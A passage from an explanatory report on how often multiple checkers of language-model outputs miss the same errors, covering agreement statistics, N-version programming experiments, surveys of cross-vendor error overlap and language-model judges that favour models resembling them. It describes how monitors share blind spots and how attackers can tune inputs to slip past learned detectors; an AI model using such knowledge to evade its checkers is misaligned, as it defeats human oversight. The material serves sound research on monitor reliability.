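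- Most measures ignore probabilities. Two models that give an option 49% and 51% count as opposed, though they barely differ.

CAPA has the same form as kappa:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

To get the observed agreement for one question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. Then average over all questions. The expected agreement is

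p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × the average of 1/(number of options − 1)

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that each model gives to the correct option. The formula assumes that independent models would spread the rest evenly over the wrong options.

Goel and colleagues work through a case with two questions and two options each. Model 1 gives the first option a probability of 0.9 on the first question and 0.8 on the second, and model 2 gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The first option is correct only on the first question, so both models get the first question right and the second wrong. Their error consistency is therefore 1. The observed agreement is 0.61, the expected agreement is about 0.51 and CAPA is 0.21.

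That score is low partly because model 2 is unsure of its answers. Comparing model 2 with itself using the same formula gives an observed agreement of 0.55 and a CAPA of only 0.09, so model 2 scores as more similar to model 1 than to itself. CAPA therefore describes how often two models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities, which is reasonable to measure but differs from the overlap between their final decisions. For yes/no verdicts without probabilities, CAPA reduces to error consistency, so A and B would score 0.29.

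### The effective number of votes

A panel of nine judges has 36 pairs, and it is convenient to have one number for all of them. Kohli borrows a formula from survey sampling, where answers from similar people carry less information than the same number of independent ones:

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ̄)

Here k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average phi over all pairs. If each judge's errors have variance σ² and every pair has correlation φ̄, the variance of the average vote is σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ̄)/k. For n independent judges, it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the formula.

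As k grows, the effective number levels off at 1/φ̄, because averaging cancels the errors that each judge makes alone but leaves the errors they share. If every pair were like A and B, with a phi of 0.31, two judges would count as 1.5 votes, five as 2.2 and ten as 2.6, and no panel could exceed 3.2. Negatively correlated judges count as more votes than there are judges. The amounts specialist and the wording specialist described earlier, with a correlation of about −0.16, together count as 2.4 votes.

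The formula treats all pairs as equally correlated. Kohli checks the result with a method that doesn't need this assumption, dividing k by the largest eigenvalue of the table of pairwise correlations. For the nine judges, the two methods agreed closely, at 2.18 and 2.16.

The effective number of votes doesn't determine how often a majority is right or how often all the judges err at once. The three trios with zero pairwise correlation described earlier each have exactly three effective votes, but their majorities differ widely in accuracy.

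### Difficulty, labels and thresholds

Checkers' misses can be positively correlated for reasons other than a shared way of working. In the earlier panel that checked a mix of easy and hard outputs, misses were independent among the easy outputs and among the hard ones, but any two checkers had a phi of 0.25 across all outputs.

A stratified permutation test can estimate how much of a correlation comes from difficulty. It shuffles A's hits and misses within each level of difficulty, does the same for B, and recalculates phi. Repeating this thousands of times shows the phi that difficulty alone would produce. Kohli applied the test to 1,000 language questions, each answered by 100 people, and sorted them into three levels of difficulty by how much people disagreed. After shuffling, phi averaged 0.06, compared with 0.39 in the real data.

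The test removes only the effect of measured difficulty. Three difficulty levels are coarse, and a question that people find clear may still be hard for language models. When Kohli used ten levels, difficulty explained 13.5% of the panel's shortfall against independent voting, up from 6.8%. Unmeasured difficulty could explain some of the rest. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, difficulty explains all of the overlap in errors between separately built checkers.

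The cause of the shared errors matters less to someone deciding whether to deploy a pair of checkers, because the hard outputs get past both either way. But the test set has to contain the same share of hard outputs as real use. If 2% of outputs in this example were hard instead of 20%, phi would be 0.05.

Pooling good and bad outputs creates correlation in the same way. If two checkers never block a good output and each independently misses 30% of bad ones, their errors have a phi of 0.18 over an even mix of good and bad outputs. Gorbett and colleagues avoid this by calculating the correlation over false claims only.

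Wrong reference labels can also make good checkers seem to err together. Suppose reviewers built a test set of 1,000 bad outputs and included 20 that are actually fine. Two excellent checkers, each missing 1% of the truly bad outputs independently, will both accept those 20. These count as 20 extra misses for each checker, and phi is 0.66 when the true value is zero. For two checkers that miss 20%, the same wrong labels produce a phi of only 0.07. Label quality therefore matters more as checkers improve. Gorbett and colleagues looked for this effect in their data, but the extra correlation they wanted to explain was largest on the dataset with the cleanest labels.

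Labels can hide shared errors too. If the labels come from a language model that makes the same mistake as both checkers, their shared miss is recorded in the table as two correct acceptances. Kohli avoided the newer version of one benchmark because some of its labels came from the same model families as the judges.

Human labels have a milder form of the problem. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that error rates calculated against fallible reviewers measure agreement with those reviewers. It gives a correction for cases where the reviewers' own error rates are known, but the correction assumes that judge and reviewer err independently for a given true answer. A similar assumption fails for pairs of checkers.

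Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, tries to do without it. The model treats each judge's score as the sum of true quality, a bias common to all the judges and the judge's own noise. Two judges and two reference sets are then enough to estimate how much of the common bias each reference set shares. But this assumes a single common bias, and both real panels that Sunkavalli tried, one of people and one of language models, failed a preliminary test of the model. Comparing the judges with one another also can't separate out a further bias that affects them all, such as one from a shared prompt template.

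Many checkers produce a score that is compared with a chosen cut-off. A lenient cut-off produces more misses, and so more joint misses, even if the checkers' errors are independent. Researchers can correct for this by adjusting the cut-off. Gorbett and colleagues compared models' yes/no answers with activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. At the default cut-off, two models both answered "yes" to 30.2% of false claims. When the researchers moved the cut-off so that the models answered "yes" as often as the probes did, the figure fell to 13.3%, so more than half of the apparent overlap came from the lenient default cut-off.

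### Pearson and tetrachoric correlation

Phi is the ordinary Pearson correlation applied to zeros and ones, and it depends on the miss rates as well as on how strongly the errors are related. The tetrachoric correlation is meant to separate the two. In its model, a checker errs when a hidden continuous quantity, such as how misleading the checker finds the output, crosses a threshold. The tetrachoric correlation is the correlation between the checkers' hidden quantities, which the model assumes are normally distributed. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu use this model for groups of language models in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026).

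For A and B, the tetrachoric correlation is about 0.62, twice their phi. If it stays at 0.62, phi is about 0.43 when each checker misses half of the bad outputs and about 0.19 when each misses 1%. Phi may therefore fall from one generation of checkers to the next only because both checkers became more accurate.

Confusing the Pearson and tetrachoric correlations can produce large errors. Chen used a normal model of this kind to predict how often 67 language models would all fail on the same mathematics problem. The observed rate was about 2.5 times the prediction. An earlier version of the analysis used the Pearson correlation (0.53) instead of the tetrachoric correlation (0.78) that the model required, which made the observed rate appear to be 32 times the prediction.

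Phi is the right input for the joint-miss formula and the effective number of votes. The tetrachoric correlation is better for comparing pairs with different miss rates, if the normality assumption is roughly true. A single pair isn't enough to test that assumption, because some hidden correlation will fit any two-by-two table exactly.

### How many bad outputs a test needs

Joint misses are rare when checkers are good, so small tests give poor estimates of how often they happen. Suppose a test finds no joint misses in 300 bad outputs. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a rate near 1% remains possible. If checkers A and B were independent, with a joint-miss rate of 0.5%, the test would find only 1.5 joint misses on average.

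Zero events in n trials is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3/n at 95% confidence. To show that a joint-miss rate is below 0.1%, a test therefore needs about 3,000 bad outputs with no joint miss among them. If one output in twenty is bad, reviewers would have to label about 60,000 outputs to find that many. Chen reports a science test on which none of the 130 questions was missed by all 52 models. A two-sided 95% interval, which is slightly stricter, still allows an all-wrong rate of almost 3%.

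Correlation estimates are also noisy. With 1,000 bad outputs, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.4 for A and B's phi, and from 1.6% to 3.7% for their joint-miss rate. Klein and colleagues found that intervals for error consistency were about 0.2 wide even with 400 trials, and that earlier studies often reported no interval.

They recommend the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws outputs from the test set at random with replacement and recalculates the measure each time to see how much it varies. The bootstrap works badly when accuracy is close to perfect. If one checker makes no errors in a resample, kappa is zero for that resample, which lowers the estimate. If a test contains no joint misses, neither does any resample, so the bootstrap puts the joint-miss rate at exactly zero. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval that Chen uses avoids this.

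In studies that compare many pairs of models, each model appears in several pairs, so the pairs are not independent observations. In one of Chen's analyses of three-model groups, an interval calculated without accounting for this overlap was about three times too narrow.

### Measuring without labels

Labels are expensive and often unavailable in production. The best-known method for working without them, devised by Dawid and Skene in 1979, estimates the error rates of several observers from their verdicts alone. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies it to language-model judges. The method starts with provisional labels, for example from a majority vote. It estimates each judge's error rates against those labels, then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each output is good or bad, giving reliable judges more weight. It repeats these two steps until the estimates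 stabilize.

This method works only if the checkers' errors are independent given the true label. Three yes/no checkers can produce eight patterns of verdicts, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. The method needs all seven to estimate the share of bad outputs and each checker's rates of false accepts and false rejects, which leaves no information for estimating correlation. More checkers give more numbers, but according to Sunkavalli, research on medical tests has found that estimates of correlation made without true diagnoses can be weak and can depend on the statistical model chosen. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the independence assumption, on the grounds that language models share too much training material, and obtains only ranges for the error rates.

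Shared errors make the method overconfident. If three checkers each miss 10% of bad outputs independently, all three will miss only 0.1% of them, so the method treats unanimous acceptance as almost proof that an output is good. If an invoice's "60 days" became "80 days" before any checker saw it, all three would accept the invoice and the method would rate it among the safest in the batch.

Gorbett and colleagues tested this by using Dawid–Skene estimates to set an upper bound on how often two models accept the same false claim. On film reviews, the true rate exceeded the bound for 51 of 78 pairs of models. The bound held more often elsewhere, and for one kind of probe on a set of reading questions it held for all 91 pairs.

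Their own method, the consistency floor, doesn't require labels or independence. It uses pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and nobody has to know which. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. The rate at which this happens is therefore a lower limit on their rate of shared errors.

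Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. The consistency floor is then 6%, and the actual rate of shared error is 10%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a flip.

When both models flip, accepting the false claim in a pair and rejecting the true one, their verdicts are consistent and look the same as those of two models that are both right about a pair in which the other claim is true. Gorbett and colleagues prove that without labels or further assumptions, no statistic can raise the lower limit on the rate of shared error. The upper limit is hardly informative, since it is the share of pairs in which both models accept at least one claim in common. If that happened in 95 of the 100 pairs, the verdicts alone would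 show only that the rate of shared error is between 6% and 95%.

The floor is also lowest for the checkers people would most like to use. A model trained to answer opposite claims consistently seldom contradicts itself, so nearly all of its errors are flips. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, the floor accounted for as little as 5% of some probes' shared errors. Two checkers may therefore often err together even when the floor is low, although a high floor proves that they do.

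That proof also depends on the claims being true opposites. In production, someone would have to generate the opposites, probably with a language model, and might pair "payment is due within 60 days" with "payment is possible after 30 days". Both claims can be true, and two checkers that rightly accept both would add to the floor.

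## Experiments on independently written software and security scanners

Software engineers measured shared errors decades before anyone used several checkers on a language model's outputs. They studied N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification, all the programs run on each input, and a majority vote decides the output. Their experiments show that writing programs separately isn't enough to make their errors independent, but that redundancy can still remove many errors, though the number varies widely between experiments.

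### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports the best-known experiment. Students wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified anti-missile system, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each version reads up to 100 radar points, tests fifteen conditions (such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius) and decides whether to launch an interceptor.

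The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project, but they could consult any reference source. Each received fifteen worked examples for debugging. A finished program then had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program because a common set might have filtered out the faults that the programs shared.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. Each run produced 241 yes/no values and counted as a failure if any value was wrong or the program crashed. They estimated that a million such inputs correspond to about twenty years of operation.

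The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the worst failed on just under 1%. The average failure rate was about 0.07%.

Two or more programs failed on 1,255 inputs. To calculate how many such inputs to expect if failures were independent, Knight and Leveson multiplied the programs' success rates to get the probability that none fails on a given input, added the probability that exactly one fails, and subtracted the total from 1. With the published failure rates, this gives about 127 inputs in a million. The test statistic, which is the difference between the observed and expected counts divided by the standard deviation under independence, was 100.51. A value of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

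Much of the excess comes from inputs on which three or more programs failed. There were 704 such inputs, whereas independent failures at the same rates would produce fewer than one. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed.

### Why different programmers failed on the same inputs

Every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so shared teaching at one of them doesn't explain the overlap. In one of the two faults that Knight and Leveson describe, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision that the task required. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one of them fail on only eight inputs.

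The other fault concerned whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. As a result, one program failed on 231 inputs and another failed on 37, all of which were among the 231. The same mistake in reasoning can therefore produce almost no overlap in failures or complete overlap, depending on the rest of the program.

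Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found two reasons that programs failed together. Some programmers had made equivalent logical errors, which suggests that parts of the problem were harder than others. Apparently different errors also caused programs to fail on the same inputs, because certain special cases caused difficulty in several parts of the solution. Eckhardt and Lee had modelled this variation in difficulty in 1985. Two checkers may therefore miss the same outputs even if a review of their code finds no common bug.

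Brilliant and colleagues thought that minor changes in how the programmers worked would do little to prevent such failures. Another option is to vary the input instead of the program. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) describes how Knight and Paul Ammann moved each radar point slightly and reran the same faulty program. Larger shifts avoided the fault more often, but some faults were much harder to avoid. The equivalent for a language-model judge would be to show it the same output in a different format or wording.

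### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, attacked the experiment over several years, as did three of his former students. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quote the objections and answer each one.

The critics said that their own study had produced a different result. Six teams at UCLA had written flight-control programs in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that a vote compares outputs, so the relevant count is coincident failures, not identical faults. They could find no published failure rates for the UCLA programs and no test of independence. Apart from input/output details, this reply seems right, because different faults had caused coincident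 failures in Knight and Leveson's own data. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, later tested 20 other programs and also rejected independence.

Critics also objected that the students had worked casually and written poor programs, which then had to pass only 200 tests. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though they conceded that the UCLA inputs may have been unusually hard. The 200 tests only determined whether a program could enter the experiment, and the students had already done their own testing.

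More testing might not have helped much, because it can remove individual faults and leave the shared ones. Ambiguities and omissions in a specification are a common source of shared faults. In a German experiment on reactor protection that Bishop cites, the specification caused 12 of the 104 faults found in total, but 10 of the 18 that survived acceptance testing.

The critics also objected that a six-page specification left little room for diversity, whereas UCLA's was 64 pages long. The reply was that UCLA's specification was longer because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which made the programs more alike.

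One critic, Mark Joseph, argued that a vote gives a wrong result only if most programs make *similar* errors, and that the 1986 analysis counted all simultaneous failures, similar or not. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no result has also failed. This disagreement matters less for checkers that only accept or reject, because any two that are wrong about the same output must have given the same verdict.

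The critics' objection about scope was stronger. The experiment used one small problem, and Knight and Leveson had themselves written that the result might not extend to others. Bishop adds that the result may be unusual because the launch program combines many conditions with "or", the same structure that made unrelated faults coincide in the reactor protection programs. He estimates that this structure could multiply coincident failures by ten to a hundred, which would make the launch problem something of a worst case.

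### Dependent but still useful

Redundancy can reduce failures even when programs don't fail independently. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) averaged the results over every possible trio of the 1986 programs. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million and a majority vote of three on about 37, so voting reduced failures by a factor of 19. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been about 640.

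A pair is closer to a strict ensemble of two checkers. The 1986 counts imply that an average pair of programs failed together on 13 inputs in a million, compared with 0.36 under independence. Counting only the inputs on which both programs failed cut failures by a factor of about 54, instead of the roughly 1,900 expected under independence. Someone who assumed independence would have underestimated the remaining risk by a factor of 36, but would still have been right to add the second program.

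The size of the gain is hard to predict. Les Hatton argued in 1997 that several ordinary programs are a better investment than one excellent program, and that the advantage grows as programs improve. Littlewood and colleagues tested the second claim by removing the worst of the 1986 programs one at a time. The gain from voting fell from 19-fold to 7-fold after four removals, then rose unevenly to 92-fold after fifteen. In the NASA data, the gain ranged from 2-fold to 64-fold across six operating conditions and was mostly smaller where the programs were more reliable. They concluded that nobody can tell in advance which trend will apply.

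Some later experiments found larger gains. Bishop reports that voting reduced failures about 13-fold in a 1993 flight-control experiment, or 58-fold when the programs could also correct their internal values from one another. He attributes the larger gains mainly to better programs with fewer common faults. After a second acceptance test, 11 of the 12 programs had no known faults.

In their 2005 paper *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, Cai, Lyu and Vouk studied programs that 34 student teams in Hong Kong wrote for an aircraft navigation unit. The teams worked from a mature specification, and each program had to pass about 1,200 acceptance tests. In 100,000 further tests, 30 programs never failed, and the other four produced 57 coincident failures, each involving two programs.

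Cai and colleagues put the benefit of three programs over one at 900 to 20,000 times, which overstates the gain from a majority vote. They divide the 57 coincident failures by the number of possible trios, as if each failing pair belonged to only one trio, but each pair belongs to 32. Counting every trio gives a gain of about 460-fold, still far more than in 1986.

The total number of these coincident failures was also close to the figure of about 63 expected by chance, but individual pairs were far from independent. One pair failed together 25 times when 8 were expected by chance, and another never failed together when 17 were expected.

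### Programs written by language models

Language models have made these experiments easier to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents from several vendors. Of the 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language they tried, 48 produced programs that passed the 200 entry tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of these 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

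The main cause was a single mistake in geometry. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle sometimes contains them. Programs in all three languages failed on the same 419 inputs. There were 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs had failures, and in 81 of those pairs, both failed on exactly the same inputs. Changing the programming language therefore did little to change the models' approach to the problem.

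The table compares the three experiments whose published counts allow a calculation of what independence would have achieved.

| Experiment | Failures per million, one program | Failures per million, vote of three | Reduction | Reduction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 700 | 37 | 19-fold | about 640-fold |
| Cai and colleagues | 1,390 | 3 | about 460-fold | about 410-fold |
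| Ron and colleagues | 387 | 131 | 3-fold | about 1,250-fold |

Ron and colleagues call their result strong evidence for N-version programming with agents. Voting helped on average, and 68% of trios had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs. But the 3-fold reduction is small compared with those in the earlier experiments, and much of it comes from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Voting could not correct the failures on the 419 inputs when two programs in a trio had made the circle mistake.

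Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, with 224 programming-contest problems instead of one. They used twelve models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-v3.2. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of five languages and three prompt styles, which gave 900 programs per problem across all the models. The researchers had already excluded problems that were too easy or too hard. They then discarded the 41% of programs that failed basic tests and ran the rest on ten ordinary tests and about twenty edge cases per problem.

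For each pair of programs, the study compared the number of shared failures with the number expected if each program's failures were spread randomly across the tests. If two programs each fail three of ten tests, they would share 0.9 failures on average by chance. Sharing all three would put the pair 3 standard deviations above that average. The average pair was 2.04 standard deviations above chance on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases.

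To measure the benefit of voting, Nogueira and colleagues counted a group as correct on a problem only if its majority passed every test. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. They then divided each gain by the gain that independent failures would have produced:

| Programs that vote | Share of the independent gain, all groups | All from one model | From at least two models |
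|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

With five independent programs, reliability would have been about 0.95. Mixing models helped much more than mixing languages, and prompt style hardly mattered. The best pair of models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 69% of the available gain when five programs voted. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which reached 0.98 alone and 0.97 in votes with GPT-4.1-mini. Majority voting can therefore be less reliable than using the stronger model alone, even when the other model makes somewhat different mistakes.

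Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, yet most made the same underlying mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring its layout. Low overlap in failures on a test set may therefore hide a shared weakness that other inputs would expose.

The comparison with chance treats all tests of one type as equally hard, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the excess. The study also left out the largest models of its time, and stronger models tended to fail in more distinctive ways, so the 0.44 figure may not hold for newer models.

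### From programs to scanners and other checkers

Independently written programs are an imperfect guide to checkers, partly because they fail much less often. When each program fails on 0.07% of inputs, voting could reduce failures several hundredfold if the failures were independent. For three checkers that each miss 10% of bad outputs, voting reduces misses less than fourfold, even if the misses are independent.

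The programs in these experiments also did the same job in broadly the same way. They are more like several language-model judges given the same instructions than like a judge and an arithmetic rule. The results are good evidence against assuming that errors are independent when programs come from separate developers or vendors. They are much weaker evidence about mixing rules with learned checkers, because those two methods differ more than the programs did.

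Antivirus engines and intrusion detectors are closer to checkers in that they flag or pass whatever they inspect. But none of these experiments ran such scanners, so the gains above can't show how much malware a second engine would catch. Random radar points also don't adapt to the programs that read them, whereas Ghanem (2026) notes in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that an attacker who understands a learned detector can design inputs to evade it. If attackers adjust their malware until it gets past several popular engines, those engines will miss more attacks in common than a test on older malware would suggest.

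A model that scans AI-written code for security flaws may share blind spots with the model that wrote the code. Ghanem proposes measuring this by dividing the scanner's miss rate on flaws that the code-writing model produced by its miss rate on flaws that someone planted independently. A scanner that misses 30% of the first kind and 10% of the second would score 3, and a score of 1 would indicate independence. Ghanem expects code analysers with fixed rules to score better than learned scanners on the types of flaw they cover, but reports no experiment. A high score could also arise because planted flaws are easier to find.

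## Surveys of language models: do vendor and architecture separate their errors?

In surveys that compare the answers of dozens or hundreds of language models to the same questions, models from different vendors make the same mistakes far more often than expected by chance. Choosing a different vendor usually reduces the overlap only slightly. Most of these models were answering questions rather than checking work, so the results apply only indirectly to checkers.

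### Same wrong answers, different vendors

Kim and colleagues used three datasets. The first covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models. The second covers 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. For the third, they asked 20 models to rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and rated 450 of the 1,800 pairings by hand.

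When two models were both wrong on a Hugging Face question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% if they had chosen at random. On HELM, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random. The rate was above chance for every pair of models on Hugging Face and for 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much sharing a vendor increases the similarity of models' errors when the models have average accuracy. Chen made a similar comparison of 15 models from nine families, measuring the correlation between their errors.

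| Data | Measure | Different vendors | Same vendor | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | same wrong answer when both err | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| Kim and colleagues, HELM | same wrong answer when both err | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Kim and colleagues, résumés | correlation of rating errors | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Chen, mixed easier benchmarks | correlation of errors | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0 |
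| Chen, harder benchmark | correlation of errors | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0 |

On HELM, changing vendor removes about 7% of the agreement above chance. On Hugging Face it removes about 20%, or about a third if the two models also have different base architectures. If two models each err on 10% of questions, the formula given earlier converts Chen's correlation of 0.53 to a joint error rate of 5.8%, and 0.46 to 5.1%. The rate would be 1% if their errors were independent.

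These small vendor effects are also uncertain. The HELM regression treats 2,485 pairs of models as independent observations even though some pairs share a model, so the true margin of error is probably wider than the published one. The résumé effect is too small to distinguish from zero. Chen gives no margin of error for the difference between same-family and cross-family pairs.

Using more than one model matters more than using more than one vendor. Chen found that errors had a correlation of 0.80 across repeated answers from one model, but an average correlation of 0.42 across six different models of similar accuracy. Combining three different models was 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average than combining three answers from the best one. The different models did better in all 60 splits of the data, but on a mathematics benchmark their 2-point advantage was not statistically significant.

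The models in a trio needed to be similarly accurate. Across all 455 possible trios of the 15 models, Chen found that a majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member on the harder benchmark and 2 points less accurate on the easier ones.

Different vendor names can also hide a close relationship between models. On HELM, a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. For two closely related models from Meta, the figure was lower, at 97%. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the Google and Writer models, but pairing them as checkers because they came from different companies would have gained almost nothing.

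The résumé figures need more caution than the others because they depend on human ratings. If a person rates a résumé too low, every model that rates it correctly appears to err in the same direction. This problem is worse in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which reports error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. It defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so all the models' errors on a question contain the same outcome. Two forecasters who chose their probabilities at random, with a standard deviation of 0.25, would have an error correlation of 0.8 if the events happened half the time. The high correlations are therefore weak evidence that the three models share mistakes.

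### More accurate models err more alike

In Kim and colleagues' regression for HELM, accuracy matters more than vendor. Two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time when both err, up from 60% for average models. That increase is six times the effect of a shared vendor. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy adds about 5 percentage points, slightly less than a shared vendor does.

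Goel and colleagues found a similar pattern in 130 models on two benchmarks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. Similarity, measured by CAPA, rose with accuracy in all 14 subjects of one benchmark and in most tasks of the other.

Models becoming surer of their answers can alone raise CAPA, but it can't fully explain the trend, which also appeared when Goel and colleagues ignored the models' probabilities and when they used error consistency instead. Another measure, which compares the models' probabilities without adjusting for accuracy, showed no clear trend.

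Both studies adjust for accuracy, so the trend means that as models improve, their joint errors fall more slowly than their separate error rates would suggest. A pair of better models doesn't necessarily let more errors through, because better models have fewer errors to share. Most of the models in both surveys date from 2024 or earlier, so the trend may have changed since.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

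Chen's main experiment tested 67 models from 21 vendors, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 17 of 330 problems from a mathematics benchmark (5.2%), all 67 models were wrong. A statistical model based on the normal distribution, fitted to the correlation between every pair of models, predicted about 2.3%.

The all-wrong rate is based on only 17 events, and its 95% interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. Two other tests produced similar rates from even fewer events. All 67 models failed on 13 of 298 harder mathematics problems, and all 18 models failed on 5 of 63 programming problems.

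The gap between the observed and predicted rates widened as Chen added models, so it matters less for small groups of checkers. Few organisations would run close to 67 checkers on one output.

For someone who wants a second opinion, it is more useful to know how often any other model is right when the best one is wrong. The best model failed on 16.4% of the mathematics problems, and on about a third of those, all 66 other models failed too. At least one was right on the rest, but it is difficult to tell which. On the easier benchmarks, Chen tested four programs that choose a model for each question, and none was clearly better than always using the best model.

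The result was very different on the multiple-choice science test mentioned earlier, where no question was missed by every model. Chen then removed the options and asked 18 models to answer in their own words. All 18 missed the same 10 questions, or 12.7% of the 79 for which every model gave a usable answer.

Lucky guesses explain much of the contrast. If 18 models all guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 99.4% of the time. A multiple-choice test can therefore make a group appear to have no shared blind spots even when every model is guessing. Luck can affect yes/no checkers in the same way. If ten checkers each decided by coin toss, they would all pass a given bad output only about once in a thousand times, but a good output would also almost always fail at least one of them.

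The 12.7% figure depends on the grading. Five language models marked the free-response answers by majority vote. Only 3 questions would have counted as all-wrong if one favourable verdict had been enough to accept an answer, and 19 would have if all five judges had needed to agree to accept it. Removing the options may also have made some questions ambiguous, for instance about the unit or level of detail expected.

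### From answering questions to judging answers

A checker decides whether to accept an answer, which may be easier than producing one. Two models that fail to solve the same problem might still both notice a flawed solution, so correlations between models' answers can't establish how often two checkers would miss the same error.

Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key and marked the other models against it. Suppose the model that supplies the key, called the judge, is right on 80 of 100 questions and a weaker model is right on 60. Both are right on 55 questions and both are wrong on 15. If they choose the same wrong answer on 9 of those 15, the judge marks 64 of the weaker model's answers as correct, which is 4 too many. With four options per question and random errors, they would agree on only 5 of the 15. The judge's total of 60 would then be accurate, although it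 would accept 5 wrong answers and reject 5 right ones.

In the HELM data, every judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, and some gave an extra advantage to models from their own vendor. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they can't mark a right answer correct if they got the question wrong. A weaker judge is therefore a poor way to rank stronger models, even without favouritism.

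Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge, without an answer key, whether written answers from up to 39 models to 8,707 questions were correct. They used a separate multiple-choice version of the same questions to measure how similar each judge's errors were to each model's. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose errors were more like their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and error similarity.

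Some of that correlation arises because good models resemble good judges. After controlling for the accuracy of the model being judged, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65 and still statistically significant for every judge. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was 10 percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

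Goel and colleagues point out that this correlation doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher marks. Their analysis also doesn't measure how often two judges accepted the same wrong answer. But if a model and both of its judges share a misconception, neither judge is likely to catch the resulting error, so similarity to the model being checked is one plausible reason two judges would miss the same error.

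### Why models from different vendors err alike

Some of the agreement may come from the questions. A wrong option can tempt anyone who makes a common mistake, and random choice is then too low a baseline for agreement. *ADAGE* (2026), a test of reasoning about proverbs, found that wrong answers clustered on the same option in Arabic, Japanese and Amharic, and attributed this partly to the design of the wrong options.

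Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested this explanation on the leaderboards used by Kim and colleagues, who included Garg. They fitted a statistical model in which each language model has an ability and each answer option has a difficulty, then looked for correlation that ability and difficulty could not explain. Much of the apparent correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

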